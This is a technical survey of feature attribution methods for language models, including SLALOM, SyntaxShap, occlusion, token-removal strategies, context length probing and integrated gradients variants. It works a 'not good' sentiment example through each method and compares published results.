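SLALOM predicted how removing up to ten tokens from a text would change the output, with up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. But it had no advantage at ranking tokens. Averaged over three models, SLALOM and SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values, both scored 0.032 on a test where lower is better. On GPT-2, the only decoder among the three, SHAP was slightly ahead, with 0.042 against 0.050. SLALOM was faster, taking 3.8 seconds per explanation to SHAP's 11.6.

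SLALOM itself ignores word order, since swapping two tokens only swaps two terms in a sum. It also can't represent the negation in "not good". The only word in a one-word text has a weight of 1, so the value of "not" has to be 0 and that of "good" has to be positive. A weighted average of 0 and a positive number can't be negative, whatever the importance of each word. The dispute over additivity is about how words combine, so settling it would not show whether a model uses their order.

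### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on all methods that are both complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. They call a method linear if, for any model that adds up functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Their theorem covers questions about small changes near the input, such as whether increasing an applicant's income would raise the predicted chance of a loan.

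Suppose an analyst uses the attribution to decide between two answers. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity the worst-case probability of ruling it out when it is absent. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

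The proof depends on what the model does far from the input. Complete scores must account for the whole difference in output between the input and the baseline. If one model's output rises near the input and another's falls, changing both models further away can therefore give the feature the same score in each. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model exists for every combination of local behaviour and score.

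Their experiments suggest that this also happens outside the worst case. They trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to predict whether the output was sensitive to a feature and in which direction the feature would move it. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data but not on the images. None of the experiments used text.

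The theorem applies to "not good" by analogy, because it isn't about order and its formal version assumes continuous features. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, it would extend to discrete features with more than a few possible values, but a token that is either present or absent has only two. The two models in the running example have identical attributions but react in opposite ways to a swap, which makes them similar to the pairs of models in the proof.

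Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly on many relevant inputs. In one of their examples, with ten continuous features, this takes about 20,000 evaluations. Answering a question about word order likewise requires testing the model on texts with their words rearranged. "Not good" has only one other arrangement, but longer texts have far too many to test, so the analyst has to choose which ones matter.

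### Coalitions that follow the structure of the text

Some methods keep the idea of marginal contributions but choose the coalitions to suit the text. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) starts from a review that calls a film "not heartwarming or entertaining", where scoring "heartwarming" on its own would miss the effect of "not". According to *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024), it forms coalitions from neighbouring words. *SyntaxShap* uses the dependency tree instead. The main word of the sentence is at level 1, its dependents are at level 2, and so on. An allowed coalition contains every word above some level, any selection of words at that level and none below it. A word's score is the plain average of its contributions to the allowed coalitions at its own level and above.

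In "not good", the main word is "good", and "not" depends on it. "Good" can join only the empty coalition, so its score is +1. "Not" can join the empty coalition, where it contributes 0, or "good", where it contributes −2, so its score is −1. The scores add up to 0, but the model's output is −1, so SyntaxShap is not complete. The cause is the restricted set of coalitions and the plain average. Amara and colleagues instead attribute it to the model's score, which doesn't always rise as words are added, but ordinary Shapley values are complete for such scores too, including the one in this example.

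The restriction greatly reduces computation. For 15 words, ordinary Shapley values require 15 × 2¹⁴ = 245,760 marginal contributions, while SyntaxShap requires 270 if the words are spread evenly over five levels.

Amara and colleagues tested the method on next-token predictions by Mistral 7B and GPT-2. They kept the half of the words with the highest scores and measured how far the probabilities of the ten likeliest next tokens fell. Lower numbers are better:

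| Method | Mistral, Negation | Mistral, Generics | Mistral, ROCStories | GPT-2, Negation | GPT-2, Generics | GPT-2, ROCStories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.684 | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.251 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
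| SyntaxShap, upper levels weighted more | 0.449 | 0.674 | 0.637 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.414 |

SyntaxShap did best on Mistral, but on GPT-2 it did worse than both ordinary Shapley values and the removal of single words. Oddly, sampled Shapley values did worse than random scores on all three datasets with Mistral. Something in the set-up may have put them at a disadvantage, so it isn't clear how much of SyntaxShap's lead comes from syntax. Amara and colleagues got the same ranking of methods whether they hid the discarded words in the test by setting the attention to those words to zero or by replacing them with random tokens.

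Amara and colleagues also looked at 22 sentences in which Mistral seemed to ignore a negation, such as "A father is not a father", where the model predicted the last word. SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in over 80% of them. They had expected a low rank and interpreted the result as a mismatch between human and machine reasoning. But a prediction can depend on "not" without making sense. Without "not", the model might well give "father" a lower probability after "A father is a".

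A dependency tree records grammatical relations, not word order. In both "Anna owes Ben money" and "Ben owes Anna money", "owes" is at level 1 and the other three words are at level 2. SyntaxShap therefore allows the same sets of words in both sentences and, like ordinary Shapley values, never swaps the names.

TextGenSHAP groups words by sentence and document to make long texts manageable. It builds on the Owen value, which averages only over joining orders in which the members of a group join consecutively. If "not" and "good" form a group and "cheap" stands alone, four of the six joining orders remain, because "cheap" can't join between the other two. Enouen and colleagues first score documents, then the sentences in the high-scoring documents, then the words in the high-scoring sentences. The groups follow the layout of the text, but an earlier document doesn't have to join before a later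 one.

Removing words can also change the answer the model writes. Enouen and colleagues therefore credit a token for each answer whose probability it raises. To save time, their method, TextGenSHAP, reuses answers from earlier runs as guesses in later ones. With ten documents and 100 sampled joining orders, ordinary Shapley values took 12 to 20 hours per question, while TextGenSHAP took about an hour or less. With ten joining orders, TextGenSHAP cut the time for the larger model from about two hours to five minutes.

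Enouen and colleagues then used the scores to re-rank retrieved passages, with a summary measure of how many relevant passages ranked near the top. On the Natural Questions dataset, the scores raised this measure from 84.2 to 88.5, though ranking by attention weights did almost as well, at 88.4. On MIRACL, another retrieval dataset, the scores lowered it from 80.2 to 77.3 with the original relevance labels but raised it from 84.5 to 86.4 with labels extended by a language model. These tests measure how well the scores locate useful passages and don't involve changing the word order.

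All the models in these experiments belong to the T5 family, in which an encoder processes the input before a decoder generates the answer. One of them encodes each passage separately, so Enouen and colleagues could encode the passages once and then include or exclude each one, which cut the time for computing document scores from minutes to under ten seconds. This shortcut doesn't carry over directly to a decoder-only model that processes all the documents as one text, because removing an early document can change the vectors of every document after it.

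## What does removing a token do to the tokens that remain?

Occlusion scores a token by removing it and recording how much the output changes. If f(x) is the model's score for the full text and f(x₋ᵢ) its score for the text without token i, the token receives

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ).

A text of n tokens takes only n + 1 runs of the model, compared with 2ⁿ for exact Shapley values. The order-sensitive model in the running example returns −1 for "not good", +1 for "good" and 0 for "not", so

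a(not) = −1 − (+1) = −2 and a(good) = −1 − 0 = −1.

The occlusion scores add up to −3, but going from the empty text to "not good" changes the output by only −1. The two words have an interaction of −2, and removing either word removes all of it, so occlusion counts it twice. Shapley values give each word half of the interaction, so they add up to −1. The order-blind model gets the same occlusion scores, just as it got the same Shapley values.

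When two words are redundant, occlusion can miss both. Suppose a model returns +1 for any review that contains "superb" or "brilliant", and the review contains both. Removing either word leaves the other, so the output stays at +1. Both words score zero, as they would if the model ignored them, while their Shapley values are 0.5 each. Removing words in pairs would reveal the redundancy, but a text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, and removing pairs would still miss a fact that appears three times.

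### Six ways to remove a token

These calculations assume that deleting a word leaves the rest of the text as it was. In a transformer it may not. Take "The film was not good", with one token per word, and remove "not":

| Way of removing "not" | Position of "good" | Distance from "was" to "good" | What remains at position 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete it and close the gap | 4 | 1 | "good" |
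| Delete it but keep the position numbers | 5 | 2 | nothing |
| Replace it with a mask or filler token | 5 | 2 | the filler |
| Set its embedding to zero | 5 | 2 | a token without content |
| Replace it with a plausible word | 5 | 2 | the new word |
| Block attention to it in every layer | 5 | 2 | a token that no other position can read |

Deletion moves every later token one place to the left. With learned absolute encoding, each of those tokens gets a different position vector, so deleting an early token affects more of the text than deleting a late one. With rotary encoding, attention logits depend on the distances between tokens, and deletion shortens the distance only for pairs on opposite sides of the deleted token. Deleting token j from a text of n tokens affects (j − 1)(n − j) such pairs. For the middle token of a 101-token text, that is 2,500 of the 4,950 remaining pairs.

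The analyst can delete the token and keep the remaining tokens' original position numbers. *Speculative Prefill* (2025), which shortens prompts to save time, does this and reports that it is essential for retrieval and counting tasks. But some models handle skipped positions badly. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021), Vafa, Blei and colleagues gave GPT-2 the single word "the" with the learned encoding of a later position, and its top prediction for the next word was "the" again. Changing a lone token's position could not have this effect in a model with only rotary position encodings, because the token's distance to itself is zero at every position.

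Replacing a removed token with a filler keeps later tokens in their original positions if the tokenizer treats the filler as one token. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS" in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. If a tokenizer splits a filler like this into several tokens, later tokens shift to the right. Later tokens also attend to the filler, which has its own vectors.

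A token still affects the others after its embedding is set to zero. With learned absolute encoding, the model still adds the position vector. In a rotary model without bias terms, the zeroed token has a zero key in the first layer, so its attention logit is 0 for every query. Since exp(0) = 1, the token still receives a share of the attention but adds nothing to the output, which shrinks the contribution of the other tokens. Its query is also zero, so it attends equally to every token up to its position. After the first layer, the zeroed token therefore holds an average of the earlier tokens, which later layers can use.

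Replacing a token with a plausible substitute keeps the other tokens in position and gives the model an ordinary sentence, but the substitute's own meaning affects the score. If the model in the running example returned +1 for "very good" and −1 for "never good", occlusion would give "not" in "not good" a score of −2 when "very" replaces it and 0 when "never" does.

To block attention to a token, the analyst sets the attention logits for its key to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does this for every query position to avoid changing positions and retokenizing the text. Blocking a token in every layer gives the other positions exactly the vectors they would have if the analyst had deleted the token and left a gap in the position numbers. Blocking also fails for the last token of the text, because the model predicts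 the next token from that last token's own vector.

Blocking a token also increases the attention to the other words. The weights must sum to 1, so blocking token j changes every other first-layer weight αₖ to αₖ / (1 − αⱼ). If "not" had 60% of the attention at "good", the weights of the other words grow by a factor of 2.5. The change in output then reflects both the loss of "not" and the larger influence of the other words.

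In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) separate these effects by testing Llama and Mistral. They set token embeddings to zero and either let the model recompute its attention or keep the attention weights from the original text. Recomputing shows how the model would respond without those tokens' content. Keeping the original weights isolates what that content contributed to the original prediction, but the model would never do this calculation on its own.

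### Why late blocking leaves information behind

To remove a token's influence, an attention block has to start before the token's information reaches other positions. For example, "good" attends to "not" in the first layer, so the vector at "good" then contains information about both words. If the analyst blocks "not" only from the second layer onwards, later positions can't attend to it but can still get its information from "good". The prediction may stay negative, and "not" may score close to zero even though it reversed the sentiment. Activation patching, which replaces a model's internal vectors at a chosen layer, can help locate such copies.

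The same problem arises when a program processes the whole prompt, stores its keys and values, and blocks attention to a token only when the model generates its answer. The stored vectors of later prompt tokens contain information from the blocked token. To remove that information fully, the program has to recompute every token after the blocked one. The vectors stored for earlier tokens are still correct because the causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones.

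Vafa and colleagues describe this leak in connection with training. Suppose each predicted word may depend only on its own selection of earlier words. A transformer normally computes one set of vectors and uses it for all predictions, so a permitted word's vector can carry information from a forbidden word. Computing separate vectors for each prediction would prevent this, but the amount of computation would grow with the cube of the text length instead of its square.

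### How unusual is a text with missing words?

Incomplete texts may also be out-of-distribution. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) imagine a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To score a word, the analyst replaces it with a mask token and compares the two outputs. The model never saw a lone mask while learning the task, so its output for the mask depends largely on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. Hase and colleagues accept that removing the word changed this model's output, but they object that the score partly reflects these arbitrary factors, when people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

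They then compared five ways of removing tokens from BERT and RoBERTa's input, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether one sentence entails another. They removed the same randomly chosen 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with each method, so differences in accuracy came from the method. Blocking attention and using the mask token lowered accuracy least. On film reviews, zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. Averaging predictions over likely substitutes often gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method's. The substituted texts may still have been natural, since a fluent substitute can add evidence for the wrong label.

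Training on incomplete texts nearly eliminated the differences between methods. It raised BERT's accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered its accuracy on intact texts by 0.7 points on average.

BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in mask tokens during pre-training, which most decoders did not. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured the problem on Gemma 2B, a small decoder. They took 200 film reviews and changed the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method had scored highest. They counted a changed review as out-of-distribution if Gemma found it more surprising than 99% of the original reviews. The ranges below cover three attribution methods:

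| Change to the review | Out-of-distribution, instruction-tuned Gemma | Out-of-distribution, Gemma fine-tuned on reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another model fills the gaps fluently | 1–11% | 0–2% |
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Blocked attention | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Token for an unknown word | 97–100% | 1–2% |

The mask token was among the worst choices for the instruction-tuned model, the opposite of the result for BERT. But a rare token by itself makes a text more surprising, so these figures don't measure how much each change distorted the sentiment prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had trained the other model to fill the gaps in a way that would reverse the label, so the fluent texts weren't neutral either.

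The low figures for the fine-tuned model may mean that it handles missing words well, or only that it no longer detects the gaps as unusual. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier work which found that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect unusual text. A model that doesn't detect a gap as unusual may still react to it arbitrarily.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's output instead of its input. They use the term missingness bias for a systematic shift in predictions when parts of the input are missing, for example towards "healthy" in medical images. Their method, MCal, replaces the logits z with Wz + b, fitting W and b so that predictions on incomplete inputs match the model's predictions on the intact ones. MCal takes little compute, and on medical images, questions and tables it often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did.

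MCal is fitted to match the original prediction even when the missing words decided it, which is a weakness for attribution. It also suits short lists of answers better than open-ended text. With a full matrix W, it needs m² + m parameters for m possible outputs, which is 20 for four answer options but about 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000. A diagonal W would reduce the 2.5 billion to 100,000.

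### ReAGent: replacing groups of words

Other researchers have designed removal methods specifically for text generation. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, use RoBERTa to supply plausible replacements. Their method starts with random scores for the tokens in the context and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with words that RoBERTa predicts.
2. Measure Δp, the drop in the probability of the token that the analyst wants to explain.
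3. Add log[(1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp)] to the running score of each replaced token, and subtract it from the others.
4. Stop if the model still ranks the target token among its top three predictions after RoBERTa has replaced the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores.

For example, a drop of 0.5 raises the replaced tokens' scores by log 3, or about 1.1. A final softmax makes every score positive, so the scores can't show that a word made the target less likely.

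Replacing tokens in groups helps when words are redundant. Two given words are replaced together in about 9% of the rounds, and in those rounds "superb" and "brilliant" would both gain credit, whereas occlusion gives them zero.

Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six decoders from the GPT and OPT families, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Their main test sets the embeddings of high-scoring tokens to zero at random and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. They report the logarithm of the result relative to random scores. When the model completed a word pair such as Japan and Tokyo, ReAGent scored 5.40 and integrated gradients, the runner-up, scored 1.87. When the model continued a biography, ReAGent only narrowly led LIME, 1.98 to 1.91. Huang and Chan object that this test removes different amounts of text for methods with different average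 scores, so part of such a gap may not reflect better attribution.

The plausible replacements mainly saved time. With replacements from RoBERTa, the method needed between 108 and 364 rounds on average, compared with more than 3,000 when it drew them at random from the vocabulary. But random replacements gave better results for all six models on the main test, and for four of the six on a second test, which keeps the high-scoring tokens. These results are little evidence that plausible replacements produce more faithful scores.

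### Context length probing: shortening the text from the left

An analyst can avoid leaving gaps by removing tokens only from the beginning of the context. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, compare the model's predictions given only the last token, the last two, the last three, and so on. They measure how far each prediction is from the one with the longest context, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probability distributions. A token's score is how much adding it to the context reduces this divergence.

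The same procedure works for the sentiment score in the running example. "Good" joins first and contributes +1, and then "not" joins and contributes −2. The contributions sum to the full score of −1 because each step starts where the previous one ended. The procedure never evaluates "not" without "good".

A high score means a token adds information to the text that follows it. In the review with two redundant words, the later one receives all the credit and the earlier one none. Cífka and Liutkus therefore warn against taking a high score to mean that the token is important by itself.

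Each shortened text starts at position 1, so with learned absolute encoding, every remaining token gets a new position vector. Cífka and Liutkus argue that this is harmless for models such as GPT-2 because their training data consisted of blocks that began at arbitrary points in a document. Models with different training data may need fine-tuning first. Chat models could pose a further problem because their instructions are often at the beginning and would be removed first.

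The causal mask reduces the number of runs the method needs, because one run over a window of text gives a prediction at every position, each with one more token of context than the last. Moving the window one token at a time along a document of N tokens therefore gives every combination of position and context length in N runs.

Cífka and Liutkus applied the method to two GPT-2 models and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, on eight documents with up to 1,023 tokens of context. Most of the improvement in prediction came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. The exception was proper nouns, which were the hardest words to predict from short contexts but became easier than common nouns at 162 tokens and kept getting easier as the context grew.

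### Greedy rationales: training the model on gaps

Vafa and colleagues look for a rationale, the smallest set of earlier words from which the model still predicts the same next word. Finding the smallest set is computationally intractable, so their greedy algorithm starts with no words and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of the target word. In one example, the target is "bark" and the set so far contains only "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, while adding "hungry" gives it 0.13, so the algorithm adds "loud". It stops when "bark" becomes the model's top prediction.

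The algorithm relies on the model's predictions from incomplete texts. If the second of two words is missing, the correct probability of the third is an average over everything that the second could have been:

p(y₃ | y₁) = Σ f(y₃ | y₁, k) f(k | y₁),

where the sum runs over every vocabulary entry k. An ordinary model that receives only y₁, with a gap after it, has no reason to return this average. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tune it on texts with randomly missing words. They tested the idea on strings of 17 random binary digits, where the model had to say which digit was in the majority. Ordinary training and training with gaps led to equally good predictions from complete strings. After seeing only a few digits, however, the ordinary model was far too confident.

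On word pairs separated by an irrelevant sentence, greedy rationales from a fine-tuned GPT-2 averaged 7.1 tokens. Those from the best alternative, which added tokens in order of their average attention weight, averaged 14.5. Every greedy rationale included the first word of the pair, and 43% contained no tokens from the irrelevant sentence, compared with at most 13% for the other methods.

Zhao and Shan later repeated the comparison on GPT-2 but gave every method the same number of tokens as the greedy rationale. ReAGent then avoided the irrelevant sentence in 71% of cases, compared with 67% for the greedy method, but included the first word of the pair in only 93%. Much of the greedy method's original advantage therefore came from using fewer tokens to recover the prediction.

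A rationale doesn't show that the omitted words are unimportant. If either "superb" or "brilliant" is enough, the algorithm picks one and leaves out the other. Zhao and Shan point out that the rationale explains the fine-tuned model, which may not use the text in the same way as the original. Vafa and colleagues found that fine-tuning didn't make predictions on new text worse, but two models can predict equally well and still rely on different words.

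ReAGent, context length probing and greedy rationales each explain one predicted token at a time. According to *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, adding up their scores over a whole answer misses any influence that passes through words the model generated earlier.

### Probabilistic attribution: averaging over the whole vocabulary

It is possible to calculate the average over missing words without retraining the model or using a second one. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do this for one prompt token at a time. If p is the prompt, r the model's response and p(w) the prompt with vocabulary entry w in place of token i, the score is

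Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / Σ B(w) P(r | p(w)) ].

The weight B(w) is the probability that w occupies that position, given all the other words of the prompt. It is computed from the model's left-to-right probabilities using Bayes' rule, as for conditional Shapley values. Every text the model receives is complete, and if w is a single token, the other tokens keep their positions.

Suppose "not" has a 10% probability of appearing before "good", and every other word there would leave the review positive. The response "negative" then has a probability of 1 with "not" and 0.1 when averaged over all the words that could appear there, so "not" scores log 10, or about 2.3. If "not" had a 50% probability, it would score only log 2, or about 0.7, although its effect on the output would be the same.

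There is a general limit behind this. The sum in the denominator includes the original token, so it can't be smaller than B(pᵢ) P(r | p), where pᵢ is that token. It follows that

Aᵢ ≤ −log B(pᵢ).

A token that the rest of the prompt predicts with 99% certainty can't score more than about 0.01, even if changing it would reverse the response. Redundant words also score low, because a second mention of a name, for example, often makes the first easy to guess. The score measures how much information a token adds to the rest of the prompt, which can differ greatly from the effect of changing the token.

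A negative score means that the response would be more likely, on average, with other words in the token's place. Shilpika and colleagues used a negative score to repair a prompt. A small Llama model gave a confused answer to a question about a text labelled "Passage", and the second half of that word had a negative score. Based on the model's top alternatives, they changed the label to "Sentence", and the answer became more coherent.

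Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, using seven prompts. In most of the comparisons, it did better than occlusion, ReAGent and three other methods or came close to the best of them, but seven prompts are too few to establish a ranking. The method also requires far more computation than occlusion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has to run the model on 2.5 million texts for a 50-token prompt, while occlusion needs 51. They suggest including only the most likely substitutes, but haven't tested how much this would reduce accuracy.

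## Does the path used by integrated gradients suit text?

Integrated gradients moves all the token embeddings gradually from a baseline to their real values and adds up how much each small step changes the output, whereas occlusion removes a token in a single step. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed the method because the gradient at the input alone can miss an effect. In their example, the output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero even though the feature accounts for the whole output. Integrating the gradient from 0 to 2 gives the full change of 1.

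### The straight line and the joining orders

Let x be the embeddings of the text, x′ the baseline and α the fraction of the way from one to the other. The score of coordinate i is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

and a token's score is the sum over the coordinates of its embedding. The path is a straight line, so at every point all the tokens have covered the same fraction of the way. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points.

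Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α grows, the output changes at the rate Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ, and integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′). The same argument works for any smooth path from x′ to x, so completeness is no reason to prefer the straight line.

To apply the method to "not good", we need scores for half-present words. Let a run from 0 to 1 as "not" fades in, and b as "good" does. The simplest formula that matches the order-sensitive model is

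f = b − 2ab,

which gives the right score for each of the four texts when a and b are 0 or 1. The gradient is −2b for "not" and 1 − 2a for "good". On the straight line a = b = α, so

φ(not) = ∫₀¹ −2α dα = −1 and φ(good) = ∫₀¹ (1 − 2α) dα = 0.

Other paths divide the same total differently:

| Path | Score of "not" | Score of "good" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both words fade in together | −1 | 0 |
| "Not" first, then "good" | 0 | −1 |
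| "Good" first, then "not" | −2 | +1 |

A path that switches tokens on one at a time follows one order of adding them, and Shapley values average over all such paths. Here the average of the last two rows equals the first row, but this agreement depends on the formula. If f were b − 2a²b, all four texts would keep their scores and the Shapley values would stay at −1 and 0, but the straight-line path would give −4/3 to "not" and +1/3 to "good". The results would differ because integrated gradients depend on how the model responds to half-present words, which doesn't affect Shapley values.

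Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example, in which the output is the smaller of two numbers. For inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first number, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. They say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify the straight line by symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the features have equal values, they should receive equal scores. They presented the straight line as the only single path that guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they derive the method from other sets of axioms. But symmetry does little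 to justify the straight line for "not" and "good" in a model where swapping the words reverses the result.

The path also keeps "not" first and "good" second throughout. If the order-blind model follows the same formula for this text, it gets the same scores. Two real networks might respond differently to half-present words and so get different scores, but the difference wouldn't show that they treat word order differently.

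### What lies between two embeddings

A half-darkened photograph is still an image, but a point halfway between the embeddings of the baseline and "good" will almost never match the embedding of any token, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens fills only 50,000 points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The model was not trained on such in-between inputs, and the straight-line path uses them for every token at once.

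Sundararajan and colleagues accept that their starting point, an all-zero embedding, isn't a valid text input either. They defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the natural limit as words become less important.

Many decoders rescale each vector to a standard size before the first attention layer. With rotary encoding and a zero baseline, the point at α is αx, which rescales to nearly the same vector as x. The first attention layer therefore produces almost the same output at α = 0.5 as at α = 1. Its output changes noticeably only when α is so small that the constant added to prevent division by zero affects the rescaling. Much of the change in the model's output can therefore occur close to the baseline, where evenly spaced points may miss it.

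### Positions that do not exist

With learned absolute encoding, an analyst could also score word order directly by interpolating the position vectors. Suppose the path starts with the positions of "not" and "good" swapped and moves each word to its real position. By completeness, the position scores would add up to −1 − (+1) = −2 for the order-sensitive model and −1 − (−1) = 0 for the order-blind one, so this procedure could in principle tell the two models apart.

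The midpoint of the path is again a problem, because both words have the same position vector there, (p₁ + p₂)/2, which doesn't belong to any position. A zero baseline is no better, because both words start without a position. When Lu and Datta tried zero and shuffled baselines on small transformers, the scores correlated poorly with the known effects of order, and the average over shuffled baselines didn't converge easily.

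Rotary encoding has no position vector to interpolate. The analyst could interpolate the position number instead, since the rotation is well defined for fractional positions such as 1.5, but a model trained on whole-numbered positions has never processed a token at a fractional one.

### Discretized integrated gradients

One response is to bend the path towards real words. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, build the path for each word backwards, from the word to the baseline:

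1. Find the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor.
3. Keep each coordinate of the anchor that lies between the original word and the baseline. Replace the others with a value 1/m of the way from the word to the baseline.
4. Use the result as the next point on the path, and repeat the search from the anchor until there are m points.

For example, suppose the word is at (4, 2), the baseline at (0, 0) and the anchor at (3, 5), with m = 10. The 3 lies between 4 and 0, so it stays. The 5 doesn't lie between 2 and 0, so 1.8 replaces it, and the next point is (3, 1.8). Sanyal and Ren choose the anchor either by the "greedy" rule, which takes the neighbour that this correction moves least, or by "MaxCount", which takes the neighbour with the most coordinates already in range.

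The method was tested on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, each with three sets of film reviews. It beat ordinary integrated gradients and three other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. On one dataset, the average distance from a path point to the nearest word fell from 0.34 to 0.23 for DistilBERT and from 0.30 to 0.17 for BERT. People who compared highlighted sentences also preferred the new explanations, though an explanation can convince people without accurately reflecting how the model made its prediction.

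It is less clear that staying near words caused the improvement. The correlation between distance from words and the main test score ranged from 1.00 for DistilBERT on one dataset to −0.68 for RoBERTa on another. Choosing anchors carefully contributed only part of the gain. On one set of DistilBERT results, where lower is better, the straight line scored −0.446, anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary scored −0.834, and the best version of the method scored −0.878.

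The bent path is also harder to integrate. More points improve the approximation on a straight line, but they make the bent path longer, and the completeness error grew. Sanyal and Ren reduced this error from 4.9% to 1.9% by inserting midpoints between the existing points, but the test score worsened slightly, from −1.26 to −1.18.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, found much larger errors for the method, with medians of 44% for BERT on one dataset and 110% on another. They instead place evenly spaced points on the straight line and look for an anchor near each one. This lowered the median errors to 26% and 15%.

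### Sequential integrated gradients

Even if every point on a path were a real word, the words might not make sense together. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) therefore interpolates one word at a time while all the others keep their real embeddings. The baseline for each word is the full text with that word masked.

Enguehard called the method "sequential" because it applies to any model of sequences, not because of word order. Each word's score comes from a separate calculation that starts with all the other words present, so the analyst can compute the scores in any order.

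In the running example, b stays at 1 while "not" fades in, and a stays at 1 while "good" does:

φ(not) = ∫₀¹ −2 da = −2 and φ(good) = ∫₀¹ (1 − 2) db = −1.

These are the occlusion scores, and this is no coincidence. Completeness holds for each word separately, so before normalisation a word's score is

f(x) − f(x with word i masked),

which is occlusion with a mask token. Enguehard then divides all the scores by a common norm, which doesn't change their ranking.

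With exact integration, the method therefore ranks words just as masked occlusion does, but with much more computation. For a 25-word sentence and 50 steps per word, it takes 1,250 gradient calculations, while occlusion takes 26 ordinary runs of the model. Enguehard's comparison doesn't include occlusion. Its tests measure the effect of masking the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring words, so they should suit a method that scores each word by the effect of masking it.

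### The baseline can matter more than the path

Enguehard also replaced the padding token, which Sanyal and Ren had used as the baseline, with the mask token. The table gives the change in the log-probability of the predicted label on one set of film reviews after masking the highest-scoring 20% of words. Lower is better:

| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
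| Ordinary | padding | −0.95 | −0.73 | −0.66 |
| Discretized | padding | −1.22 | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Sequential | padding | −1.99 | −1.35 | −1.30 |
| Ordinary | mask | −1.96 | −1.44 | −0.98 |
| Discretized | mask | −1.69 | −0.82 | −0.78 |
| Sequential | mask | −2.02 | −1.62 | −1.19 |

With the mask baseline, ordinary integrated gradients beat the discretized version on this measure for all three models, and on two other datasets. Enguehard takes this as evidence that points between words are not the main problem. For DistilBERT, changing the ordinary method's baseline also made it perform almost as well as the sequential method.

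This result makes the evidence for the uniform variant harder to interpret. Sinha Roy and Kundu use a mask baseline, but their figures for ordinary integrated gradients on this dataset match those Sanyal and Ren published for a padding baseline, so the comparison appears to change both the path and the baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu's method scored −1.65 for DistilBERT, worse than the −1.96 Enguehard obtained with a straight path and a mask baseline.

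A good baseline should produce a neutral output. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the model's output for texts made only of filler. At 100 tokens, it was 0.07 with masks and 1.12 with padding. At one token, it was about 1.4 with either, so a mask isn't neutral at every length.

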